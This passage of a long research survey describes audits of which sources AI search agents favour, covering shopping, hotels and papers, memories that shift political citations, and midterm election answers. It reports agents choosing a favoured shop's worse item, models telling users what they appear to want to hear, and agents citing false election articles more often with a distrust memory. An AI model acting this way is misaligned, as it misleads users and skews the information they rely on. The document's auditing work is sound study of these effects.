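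The rotation method comes from *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which used it to test how models choose between interchangeable software services, such as five sources of weather data. Rotating a list mostly leaves each item next to the same neighbors, which could affect the result, but the paper reports very similar results with random orders.

### From selections to a preference score

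A source wins a comparison if the agent selected only its item, loses if the agent selected only the other item, and ties if the agent selected both or neither. A simple score, the share of wins minus the share of losses, would depend on which opponents the source faced. A shop compared mostly with Reddit threads would look better than one compared mostly with Amazon.

The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank teams that have played different opponents, solves this by giving every source a rating β. The probability that source s beats source t is

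P(s beats t) = e^βₛ / (e^βₛ + e^βₜ)

This formula has no room for ties. The statistician Roger Davidson added them in 1970 by giving the three outcomes these weights:

- s wins: e^βₛ
- t wins: e^βₜ
- tie: ν e^((βₛ + βₜ)/2)

Each outcome's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. The tie parameter ν is larger when ties are more common. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that ties are most likely between equally rated sources and that, when there is no tie, each source's chance of winning is the same as in the original model.

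Song and colleagues set the average rating to zero and defined a source's preference score as its probability of winning against an average source minus its probability of losing. Since e⁰ = 1, this is

Score = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν e^(β/2))

For a source with a rating β of 0.4, e^β is 1.49 and e^(β/2) is 1.22. If ν is 1, the score is 0.49/3.71, or about 13 percentage points. If ν is 3, it is 0.49/6.16, or about 8 points.

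| Outcome against an average source | ν = 1 | ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent selects only this source's item | 40% | 24% |
| Agent selects only the other item | 27% | 16% |
| Agent selects both or neither | 33% | 60% |
| Preference score | 13 points | 8 points |

In both cases, the source wins about 60% of the comparisons that have a winner. It gains less when ν is 3 because the agent more often treats the two items alike.

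The researchers decided which scores were distinguishable from zero by resampling whole requests and correcting for the large number of tests. They called a source preferred if its score was clearly positive, dispreferred if it was clearly negative, and neutral otherwise.

### The sources agents favored

Every model preferred some sources and avoided others in all three domains. The table shows the range of scores across the 12 models for the four most common sources in each domain.

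| Domain | Source | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Amazon | −6 | +27 |
| Shopping | Walmart | +11 | +25 |
| Shopping | eBay | −18 | +23 |
| Shopping | Target | 0 | +12 |
| Accommodation | Tripadvisor | −14 | +5 |
| Accommodation | Facebook | −52 | −19 |
| Accommodation | Expedia | −21 | −3 |
| Accommodation | Booking.com | +6 | +21 |
| Research | arXiv | +16 | +34 |
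| Research | ScienceDirect | −1 | +18 |
| Research | OpenReview | +1 | +29 |
| Research | Medium | −26 | −5 |

Of the 144 combinations of 12 models and 12 sources, 110 showed a clear preference or aversion. The median score was +15 points for the preferences and −18 for the aversions. Models mostly agreed on which sources they favored. The only clear disagreements were over Amazon and eBay, which some models clearly favored and GPT-5.4 nano clearly disfavored. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences.

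These 12 sources supplied only about a quarter of the results. Across all sources with enough data to rate, about 85% of ratings were neutral, often because there was too little evidence to establish a clear preference. For instance, only two models clearly preferred Target, but almost all gave it a slightly positive score.

The sources that agents avoided show a weakness in the matching. Of the 20 most common sources in the shopping results, most models avoided six: YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Instagram and Yahoo. None of these is mainly a shop. If a YouTube video's description mentioned every feature the user wants in a shirt, the judge would match the video with a shirt on sale at Walmart. An agent that picks the Walmart result has chosen something the user can buy.

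The research requests have a similar problem. Users asked for papers, but the list of requirements never included being a paper, on the assumption that every answer would be one. A blog post about a method could therefore meet the same requirements as the paper that introduced it. Most models avoided Medium, Reddit and YouTube, which mainly host blog posts, discussions and videos, so some of the measured preference is probably a sensible choice between kinds of page.

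### When the preferred source has the worse item

Song and colleagues tested how strong the preferences were by pairing items that met the same requirements, except that one item also met an extra requirement. They counted the comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. The table gives the median across models and domains.

| Source of the item meeting fewer requirements | Source of the item meeting more | Item meeting fewer wins |
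|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

When both sources were neutral, agents usually chose the item that met more requirements. When that item came from a dispreferred source and its rival from a preferred one, they usually chose the rival. Pairing each kind of source with a neutral one showed that, in most models, aversion led agents to reject the better item more often than preference did.

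The 68% leaves out ties and applies only to this combination of sources, so it does not mean that agents choose the worse item in 68% of searches. Based on the published rates for each model, the median also varied by domain, from about 83% for shopping to 65% for each of the other two. Shopping may have the highest rate partly because so many of its dispreferred sources are not shops. The study gives no separate rate for pairs in which both sources sell the product.

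### Hiding and swapping the source

An agent might favor Walmart's items because of something in their descriptions, not because of Walmart's name. To test this, Song and colleagues took 11 of the models' saved result lists and removed the URLs and source names. They then restored the URLs, and after that the names.

Restoring all of this information raised the scores of preferred sources by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of dispreferred sources by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models, the URL alone accounted for more than 80% of the change. Since the common sources had median scores of +15 and −18, much of the preference probably comes from other differences in the text. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures are based on different sources.

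The researchers also took 15 to 1,979 matched pairs of items per model and domain and swapped the URLs within each pair, keeping the text the same. The agent had to choose one item from each pair, which it saw with the real and swapped URLs, in both orders. In shopping, agents were 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to choose an item when it had the preferred source's URL than when it had the dispreferred one's. Llama 4 Maverick showed the largest effect, choosing the item with the preferred URL 82% of the time. The increase was 9 to 21 points for research papers and 3 to 24 points for accommodation, though three of the 12 accommodation results could have been due to chance.

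This shows that the URL itself affects the choice, but the effect may not be due to reputation alone. A product description with youtube.com beneath it looks like a video, so the swap can change what the item appears to be. Llama 3.1 8B chose the preferred source 72% of the time in the shopping swap, but in a separate test that compared Amazon only with eBay, Etsy and AliExpress, it chose Amazon 54% to 57% of the time. The tests used different prompts and methods, and Llama's preference for Amazon was already mild, but the gap suggests that preferences between real shops may be weaker than the main results imply.

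### How training can create a preference

Developers could accidentally create a source preference. Song and colleagues showed this with three small models and fictional shops such as Kelto and Varnis. They trained the models with direct preference optimization, which shows a model two possible answers and makes the preferred one more likely.

Each of 5,000 training pairs contained two real products, one of which met exactly one more requirement than the other. The better product was always the right answer, whatever its source. The researchers varied only how often the better product carried a particular shop's name. They then tested the models on products that met the same requirements, with each product appearing under both names and in both positions.

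| Share of better products with Kelto's name in training | Kelto chosen between equal products |
|---|---|
| 50% | 49% to 51% |
| 80% | 70% to 75% |
| 20% | 25% to 29% |

The figures are averages over three pairs of invented shops, and "Kelto" stands for the chosen shop in each pair. Nobody rewarded the models for picking Kelto. They learned that Kelto's products were usually better and kept favoring it when its products were no better than the other shop's.

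The same method could reduce an existing preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress between 54% and 63% of the time. After training in which Amazon had the better product in half the pairs, they chose it 50% to 52% of the time. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, the models developed a strong aversion to it and chose it 18% to 25% of the time. A developer who tried to correct a preference could therefore easily overcorrect it.

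Frequent exposure to a name during training can also make a model more likely to choose it, even without rewards. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small Qwen model on text filled with descriptions of one language-identification service. The model then chose that service from a list of five 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%. This was still below the 20% expected by chance, so exposure explained only part of the model's choices.

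Neither experiment shows where the preferences of commercial models come from. But Song and colleagues found that sources with better items on average also had higher preference scores. Among each model's 20 most common sources, the correlation was 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for accommodation and 0.68 for research. Their explanation would predict this if the training data contained a similar pattern.

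### Missing prices and changed instructions

Agents sometimes relied on a shop's reputation when information was missing. One agent compared two *Star Wars* shirts whose extracts gave no price. It chose Walmart's over eBay's, citing "typical Walmart pricing". The experiment made missing information more likely by instructing the agents to leave the price limit out of their queries.

The researchers tried three remedies on pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a preferred source and the other from a disfavored source. They either added the same affordable price to both products, told the agent that a product's URL had no relation to its price, or told it that the disfavored shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred source.

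| Model | No change | Price added | "No relation" | "Usually cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price helped every model, though Qwen hardly changed. Telling the models that the URL was irrelevant did almost nothing. Telling them that the other shop was cheap worked better, but it replaced one assumption with another that might be false. The developer would also need to know in advance which shop the model avoided.

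Blankenstein and colleagues propose a more general remedy. A separate model first removes every option that can't do the job, and software then picks one of the rest at random. Their filter almost never let through an unsuitable service, although it wrongly removed about 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice makes sense when the services all return the same weather forecast, but when choosing a hotel booking site it would ignore any useful information in the site's reputation.

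### Is it reasonable to rely on reputation?

Employers face a similar problem when they know little about an applicant, and economists call one response statistical discrimination: judging the applicant partly by the average of a group. *Degrees of Devaluation* (2026), which studies college graduates in India, gives the standard formula for the best estimate. Applied to websites, it becomes

Estimate = w × source's average + (1 − w) × what the extract shows

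The weight w rises as the extract becomes less reliable:

w = N / (N + V)

Here N is the variance of the errors in the extracts and V is the variance in quality among the source's own items.

Suppose one shop's products meet 80% of users' requirements on average and another's meet 60%. Judging by the extracts, the first shop's shirt appears to meet three of the four requirements (75%) and the second shop's appears to meet all four. If w, the weight given to the shop's average, is 0.3, the estimates are 76.5% and 88%, so the agent should choose the second shirt. If w is 0.7, they are 78.5% and 72%, so it should choose the first, even though that shirt appears to meet one requirement fewer. The choice switches from the second shirt to the first when w rises above about 0.56.

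The extracts in the study were often poor evidence of whether an item met the requirements. The judge counted most requirements as unmet if the extract didn't mention them, but a hotel may serve breakfast even if a short extract doesn't say so. An item judged to meet one requirement fewer may therefore have met just as many. The preference for some sources was also partly justified. In comparisons between preferred and dispreferred sources where one item was better, the preferred source had the better item nearly four times as often as the dispreferred source did.

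People rely on reputation too. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2003) had an established dealer sell matched batches of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new names. Buyers paid 7.6% more under the established name, a premium the researchers considered reasonable given the risk of buying from a stranger. The difference is 8.1% in the published version.

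An agent that ignored sources would also have to judge text by its content alone. Models can be bad at that, and a precise number is easier to fake than a good reputation. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reliably criticized bogus statistics when they saw a claim by itself. But when the same claim appeared among four sources, they picked the source with the bogus numbers as the most credible 76% to 100% of the time.

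Some developers want their models to consider reputation. According to the Media Research Center (2026), Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks for "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". The Center objects that the document does little to explain how Claude identifies such websites. That is a fair concern, because users can't check how Claude judges a website's reputation if the method isn't written down.

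This case for reputation is strong enough that the 68% result doesn't prove the agents wrong. Some of the winning items were probably real products competing with videos, and others may have met the requirement their extracts left out. But the result doesn't prove the agents right either, because that would require their preferences to match real differences in quality and the weight they gave to reputation to match the unreliability of the extracts. Researchers could test this by opening the pages behind these pairs and checking the disputed requirement. If most of the preferred sources' items met it, the agents had good reason to choose them.

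The missing-price experiment only partly supports the defense. If agents favored a shop solely because they expected low prices, they should have chosen it close to 50% of the time once both products showed the same price. Adding the price removed about 75% of the excess over 50% for Tulu, 52% for Llama 3.1, 21% for GPT-5.4 nano, 16% for Llama 4 Maverick and 6% for Qwen. Most of the preference in the last three models must have another cause.

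That cause could still be reasonable, because a shop's reputation also covers delivery, returns and counterfeit goods. Even a weak preference could produce a rate as high as Qwen's 94%, since an agent that always breaks ties in favor of a slightly more reliable shop would choose it 100% of the time. The product descriptions also differed, which may explain some of the choices.

Disagreement between models is harder to defend. GPT-5.4 nano gave eBay a score of −18, and GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same developer, gave it +23. These can't both be good estimates of how reliable eBay is for the same kinds of request. Khan and colleagues found a similar inconsistency with news outlets. Models treated an outlet differently depending on whether its description gave its age or the equivalent founding year.

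Even an accurate reputation disadvantages sellers whose items are better than their shop's average. A new shop may have no reputation and can't easily build one if agents keep passing over it. Song and colleagues warn that the problem could grow if developers train later models on agents' selections. For sources of facts, Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good but reject a single ranking for every context. They note that lobbyists can influence institutions and that marginalized people may know more about some subjects than official bodies do.

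Relying on reputation is easiest to justify when an agent has no better evidence and can't get any, as in this study, where the agents couldn't open pages. A shopping agent that can open Walmart's and eBay's pages has little reason to guess which shirt is cheaper. But many agents cite pages they haven't opened, so the experiment may resemble ordinary use more than its restrictions suggest.

None of the requests concerned news, so the scores don't show whether agents that search for themselves prefer the Larkton Courier to the Heartland Record. A similar study of news would need a different judge, because a short extract may be enough to check whether a shirt is blue, but not whether a report is accurate or leaves out something important. Reputation is also a more disputed guide to news than to shopping, as the argument over NewsGuard's ratings shows. An auditor could pair full articles that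 report the same verified facts and test whether agents still favor one outlet after reading both.

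## Artificial users, stored memories and controlled harnesses, 2025 to 2026

The label swaps changed the name on an article but gave the model no information about the user. In everyday use, an agent may know a lot about the user from the prompt, the conversation so far or stored memories, so two people who ask the same question may get answers that cite different outlets. Auditors test this with sock puppets, as they did with Google and YouTube, but with agents they have more ways to give a puppet its traits.

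### Where to put the trait

An auditor who wants an agent to treat an artificial user as a conservative from Larkton can convey this in at least four ways, which test different things.

| Where the trait appears | Example | What a change in sources would show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "As a conservative, I'd like to know if the minimum wage cost jobs" | The agent responds to what the user says now |
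| Conversation | Ten earlier messages complaining about taxes | The agent responds to something in those messages, perhaps only their wording |
| Location | The same question from a conservative county | The model or the search tool responds to the place |
| Memory | A stored note that the user is conservative | The agent responds to information the user may not know it has |

The prompt is the easiest to control. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected more than 16 million responses, according to Fortune (2025). Hagar cites the study as evidence that demographic details in a prompt change the answers. But someone who types "as a conservative" may want an answer suited to conservatives, so the agent may only be following an apparent instruction. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections.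 The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers studying how election answers vary by user considered it too early to draw firm conclusions about bias.

Messages written to suggest that a user is conservative also differ from other users' messages in vocabulary and subject, so a conversation gives the agent more information than the auditor intends. A stored memory keeps only a summary of the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a language model to update this summary from the old memory and a new conversation, in at most 20 sentences. An auditor could test the conversation and the summary separately. If only the conversation changed the agent's sources, the cause would be something the summary left out.

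Location is hard to separate from language. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, ran 25 bots in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal in the week before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Each bot had a residential internet address in its country. In each run, all the bots typed the same neutral query, such as "european parliament parties", into the same search engine at the same time.

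The researchers could not do the same for chatbots, so they put questions to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in each country's main language and treated the language as a substitute for location. A difference between the Polish and German answers could therefore come from the language rather than the location. The researchers collected some of the 128 answers by hand and others through OpenAI's API. ChatGPT had no web access in this test, so its answers can't be used to study how it searches.

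Damião and colleagues counted mentions of parties and politicians instead of sources. The radical right's share of Google's mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 above its 2019 election result and 17 above its share of media coverage. Its share of ChatGPT's mentions was also above its polling and past results, but not above its share of media coverage. The count includes headlines that attack a party as well as those that praise it, so it measures visibility, not support. The pattern appeared in most of the countries, which suggests that the bots' locations had little effect on it.

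### Getting a memory into ChatGPT

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) opened three new ChatGPT accounts and created two personas, one with views typical of Republican voters and the other with views typical of Democrats. The personas gave opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs but never named a party. The researchers supplied these opinions either as custom instructions, which users write themselves, or as memories, which ChatGPT creates from conversations.

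ChatGPT stored nothing when the researchers repeated the statements ten times. They then argued for each opinion in conversation, and after eight messages ChatGPT saved a long note about the Democratic persona's support for abortion rights. For the Republican persona, ChatGPT saved neither view after 20 messages against diversity programs and ten expressing concern about vaccination, so the researchers told it directly to remember them. The two personas' memories therefore differed in length and detail as well as politics.

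ChatGPT's answers to eight new questions reflected these views. When the Republican persona with custom instructions asked how to improve America, ChatGPT suggested finishing physical border barriers. It suggested clean energy to the Democratic one. But when the personas asked for three news articles from March 2025, the topics had no consistent link to the persona, and the same account mostly received different news on another day. The researchers did not analyze which outlets ChatGPT cited, so the study shows that inferred politics can change an answer but not whether they change its sources.

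The study also lacked the duplicate account that earlier search audits used to measure noise. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu used the Jaccard index to measure word overlap between answers. The Democratic persona's answers with custom instructions and its answers with memories had an average index of 0.30, higher than any pairing of a Democratic with a Republican persona (0.24 or 0.25). For the Republican persona, the same comparison gave 0.23, so its two sets of answers were no more alike than those given to personas with opposite views. Without repeated runs, it is impossible to say how much of that was due to chance.

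Puppets that behave more like people could build memories more naturally. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had language models operate 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days around and after the 2024 presidential election. They wrote 14 personas based on census data and a Pew classification of political views, and gave each persona to 80 accounts. The models read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

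The researchers varied the age, gender or location visible to X while keeping the persona's instructions the same. They wanted to measure

Response = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here E means the average, Y is an outcome such as the share of right-leaning posts, s₀ and s₁ are two versions of the visible trait, and π is how the persona behaves. If a progressive persona saw 20% right-leaning posts with a stated age of 25 and 26% with a stated age of 55, the response to stated age would be 6 percentage points. A comparison of real 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds would mix the response to stated age with differences in what they like and follow.

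The visible traits had little effect when averaged over all the personas. But for individual personas, about twice as many effects were statistically significant as would be expected by chance. These effects differed in direction, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed them.

That study concerns X's feeds, but a similar puppet could hold weeks of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT while ChatGPT writes its own memories. Morosini and colleagues expect the puppet model's biases to cancel out when they compare accounts with the same persona, but they would not cancel out between conservative and progressive personas. Hagar cites research in which models caricatured the political groups they simulated.

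### TRACE, a harness the auditor controls

Hagar instead replaced the product with a harness that the auditor can inspect and change. TRACE, short for Transparent Research on Agent Contexts and Environments, runs on Pi, an open-source harness that also underlies the personal assistant OpenClaw. The auditor sets up a standard agent and then variants that change only one component: the model, the system prompt, the tools or the memory. TRACE runs each variant repeatedly in random order and records everything the harness sends to the model.

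Auditors can also control what the memory notes contain, which ones the harness retrieves, how it words them and where it places them in the model's input. In a commercial product, an outsider has at best partial control over the notes' contents and usually none over the rest.

Hagar used TRACE to test whether memories change the sources that agents cite when asked about the 2026 US midterms. The five questions included which party would win the Senate and whether fraud was likely to play a role. For each question, the search tool returned the same ten articles regardless of the agent's query. The agent saw each article's title, web address and first 40 words, and could open a saved copy.

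Real AI systems had cited 40 of the 50 articles when answering these questions in September. For three questions, they cited too few right-leaning articles for a balanced set, so Hagar found five more elsewhere. The remaining five were the articles with false or conspiratorial claims, one per question.

Each run had either no memory or one of nine:

| Type of memory | What it contained |
|---|---|
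| Party | The user identifies as a Republican, or as a Democrat |
| Occupation | The user is a college professor, or a real estate broker |
| Publisher | The user likes to read a named left, center or right publisher |
| Distrust | The user distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity |
| Placebo | The user keeps a houseplant |

The harness placed the memory in a hidden message before the question, with no instructions on how to use it. Three OpenAI models and three Anthropic models answered each question ten times in each of the ten conditions, producing 3,000 answers. Hagar shuffled the articles between repetitions but used the same order for every model and memory within a repetition. Each answer with a memory could therefore be matched to one without a memory from the same model, for the same question and article order.

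To measure political lean, Hagar used

Balance = (R − L) / n

where R and L are the numbers of right- and left-leaning articles among the first three cited, and n is the number of articles counted, at most three. Two left-leaning articles and one right-leaning one give −0.33. Replacing one of the left-leaning articles with a right-leaning one changes the balance to +0.33, a shift of 0.67.

Hagar tested whether the differences could be due to chance by randomly swapping the labels "memory" and "no memory" within pairs 100,000 times and checking how often the average difference was at least as large as the real one. The table shows how the answers with a memory differed from those without one, averaged over the six models.

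| Memory | What changed | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +33.0 points | 28.7 to 37.7 |
| Likes a center publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +32.7 points | 28.0 to 37.3 |
| Likes a right publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +39.0 points | 34.3 to 43.7 |
| Republican | Balance | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
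| Democrat | Balance | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| Distrust | Balance | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| Distrust | Article with false claims cited anywhere | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |

The publisher memories had the largest effects, but they worked differently in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models cited only about three articles per answer, so the memory often added a publisher they would otherwise have left out. When the preferred publisher was right-leaning, the share of answers that cited it among the first three rose from 8% to 58% for GPT-6 Luna and from 24% to 78% for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models already cited about seven of the ten articles, so the memory mainly moved the preferred publisher up the list.

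The Republican memory shifted balance by as much as replacing a left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. The effect was statistically clear only for Sol (+0.24) and Astra (+0.13), though the other four models' estimates were also positive. The occupation memories had no clear effect, even though professor is among the most Democratic occupations in the US and real estate broker among the most Republican. The agents either didn't infer the user's politics from the job or didn't act on the inference.

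The rise in citations of articles with false claims came entirely from Anthropic's models, as OpenAI's models never cited those articles. Opus 5.5 cited them in 24% of answers without a memory and 54% with the distrust memory. Fable 5.1 rose from 6% to 20%, which could have been due to chance, and Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26% to 20%.

This result is less secure than the others. When Hagar reanalyzed the data with a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, the estimate for Anthropic's models was +6.5 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +13.8. Removing either of two questions also made the original result inconclusive. Distrust alone may not explain the change, because the memory also mentioned the user's theory about the election.

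Results for single models also need careful interpretation. The houseplant memory had no detectable effect on average, but Opus's balance was 0.133 further right with it than without a memory, not much less than the 0.173 shift with the distrust memory. Hagar measured both shifts against the same 50 Opus answers without a memory. If those answers happened to lean unusually far left, both memories would seem to move the citations right.

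The intervals also apply only to these five questions, because Hagar resampled the repeated answers within each question, not the questions. The publisher and Republican effects persisted when Hagar removed any one question, but five questions cannot represent political searches in general. Real memories may also contain dozens of notes about recipes and work, so one line about politics might have less effect.

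### When a memory helps the user

An agent can help users by following their stated preferences. A Larkton resident who says she likes the Heartland Record may be glad to see its reporting. But people can enjoy an outlet without trusting it on every subject. For the question about election fraud, the right-leaning publisher was American Thinker and the center one was the Pew Research Center. Someone who likes American Thinker's commentary may still want the agent to check a claim about fraud against the best available evidence.

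Adjusting sources to the user's party is harder to defend, since the user hasn't expressed a preference about sources and the likely winner of the Senate doesn't depend on who asks. Yet the Republican memory made some agents' citations more balanced. Sol's average, for example, moved from −0.36 to about −0.12, which still leans left. The memory reduced a bias relative to the pool, which had equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles, but introduced one relative to the same agent's answers without a memory. If the original lean was a fault, the developer should correct it for everyone, including Democrats and people who never mention their politics.

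The distrust memory could also lead to a useful answer, such as one that cites a false article and explains its errors to a user with a theory about election fraud. Hagar's count includes such citations, so someone would have to read the answers to tell whether Opus was correcting the claims or spreading them.

Users can judge this kind of personalization only if they know about it. An agent could mention that it put the Record first because of a stored preference and offer to answer again without using that preference. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu argue that developers shouldn't personalize answers to requests for information at all. That is too broad, because someone who asks about voter registration needs the deadline for her own state. A better rule would let the agent use memories to decide which facts are relevant, but not which claims are well supported.

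### Models that guess who is asking

An artificial user with no stated traits is not necessarily neutral, since a model may infer the user's traits from the question. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this in April 2026 in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, using six models and standard political questionnaires. They asked each question either with no introduction or with one such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

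The table shows how often the models' answers to 500 strongly partisan questions were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. In a separate test on 30 of the most partisan questions, the researchers asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear.

| Person asking | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across models) | Model says the person wants the Democratic answer (average) |
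|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70% to 77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14% to 43% | 19% |

When asked who was probably behind an unmarked question, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure how models adjust their answers to suit a presumed auditor. Telling the models that an academic auditor was asking hardly changed their answers, which fits this explanation.

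The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the models lean left by default and defer to users who state a different view. The researchers argue against a fixed ideology because the models that started furthest left moved furthest right when a Republican asked. But if the models end up in similar places, those that start further left must move further right, so this pattern fits many explanations. When the models report what the person wants, they could also be repeating the answer they consider best.

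In another of their tests, introducing the person asking as a student doing civics homework produced almost the same answers as giving no introduction. Introducing them as an "ordinary American" or a retiree moved the answers to the right, but by less than a tenth as much as introducing them as a conservative Republican. An audit without a stated identity may therefore be a fair guide to the answers people get if they don't reveal their politics, but a poor one for conservatives who do.

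The same idea could explain why the Democratic memory had so little effect in Hagar's experiment. If the agents already treated an unidentified user as somewhat left of center, a memory that confirmed it would change little. This is speculative, because Törnberg and Schimmel measured answers to questionnaires, not choices of sources. Hagar suggests instead that citations already leaned left and had less room to move further. But no model's average was below −0.36 without a memory, and an agent could have reached −1 by citing only left-leaning articles.

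An agent in TRACE might also recognize that it is in a test, because its search tool returns the same articles for every query, unlike a real search engine. If the agent became suspicious equally often with and without a memory, the comparison would still show that the memory mattered, but the effect might differ in size in everyday use. Auditors could make the test less obvious by mixing political questions with ordinary requests and using prompts written by real users. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend varying the stated identity of the person asking and reporting the results for each identity.

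### Whether the test represents the product

TRACE is not designed to reproduce ChatGPT or Claude as users experience them. Those products have their own system prompts, memory systems and search tools, any of which could strengthen or weaken the effects Hagar found. API tests have a similar weakness, even when they use the same model as the product.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of the voting questions in an October sample. Gardner founded Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that commissioned the test. According to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface.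 The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on Claude's website.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since an API test would not include a safeguard built into the website's harness. The nonprofit's website test answers the objection if it was large enough and used similar questions. If an auditor asked 100 questions through the API and another 100 on the website, and found errors in 33 of the API answers and 25 of the website answers, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +21 percentage points. Similar-looking results like these are consistent with either no difference or a large one. Asking both versions the same questions on the same day would usually give a more precise comparison.

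Similar error rates would not show that the two versions use similar sources, because two answers can give the same correct deadline while citing different sites. In the shopping test, the website and API versions of ChatGPT cited mostly different domains. The interface can also affect whether a chatbot answers. Damião and colleagues found that chatbots refused election questions at different rates through the API than through other access.

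An auditor could use TRACE to find which memories matter and then repeat the most important comparisons on ChatGPT itself. For the publisher memories, the auditor would create several new accounts and tell ChatGPT in each that the user likes the Heartland Record, then create the same number of accounts and mention a houseplant instead. The auditor would check what ChatGPT had stored, then ask the same questions from every account at the same time. Live search results would vary, so the auditor would also have to check whether the Record appeared more often among the pages ChatGPT retrieved or only among those it cited. If the website hides the retrieved pages, the test could still show that the memory changed the citations, but not whether the change began in retrieval or in the choice of what to cite.

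## The 2026 US midterm elections as a test

Hagar's experiment on stored memories used questions about the midterms, but the agents chose from saved articles. In the weeks before the vote on November 3, 2026, other researchers and several newsrooms asked agents that searched the live web questions about the election. Some of the sites those agents cited were only a few months old, and political groups had designed them to look like local newspapers.

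### Five models and 35 Senate races

Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, recorded what five models searched for, found and cited. Every day from October 17 to November 3, they asked each model the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers. One answer per model, race and day would have made 3,150, so each model apparently answered each question about five times a day.

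The question did not specify what a voter needs to know, so each model had to choose, and even their first searches differed. The table shows four of the five models.

| Model | What it searched for | Most-used news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | Associated Press (AP) |
| Claude | Polls in 30% of answers, positions in 6% | Yahoo |
| Gemini | Candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | PBS |
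| Grok | Candidates, issues and how to vote | The New York Times |

About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind of site. More than half of its citations went to news, and it also cited Wikipedia and polls. GPT's searches for candidates' positions probably brought up more campaign pages, so its citations don't show that it treats candidates as more reliable than Claude does.

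Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. Chance variation probably can't explain this, because two runs of Gemini in Grossman and colleagues' study shared 46% of their pages. But that study asked different questions, and a better comparison would use the five daily repeats to measure how much each model's sources overlap between runs. The models may also have relied on the same reporting more often than the overlap suggests, since Yahoo republishes other outlets' articles.

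Repeating the same questions doesn't show that the results hold for other questions, and which sources get cited depends heavily on the question. Gardner reports a larger count of 1.57 million citations from seven AI platforms, using questions worded exactly like popular Google searches about 63 close races. Campaign sites received 4.6% of those citations. When the questions repeated attacks on Democratic candidates, the share going to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%, while the share going to local news rose to 31% and to partisan outlets rose to 8.3%.

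Across all of Gardner's questions, local and regional outlets received 17% of citations and national outlets 10.8%. A website that passes for a local newspaper could therefore reach many voters through agents.

### Partisan sites posing as local news

Political groups built such sites long before agents could cite them. The New York Sun's *Democrats Fire Up ‘Fake News’ Websites to Sway Battleground State Voters* describes as many as 1,200 conservative sites that the company Metric Media set up ahead of the 2020 election. Critics call them "pink slime", after a cheap filler used in beef.

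NewsGuard's analysts tested how often agents cite these sites and published the results in Politico Magazine on September 25, 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the analysts collected 168 answers from seven chatbots to election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. At least one of these sites appeared in 48.2% of the answers, but only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

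The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site, out of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
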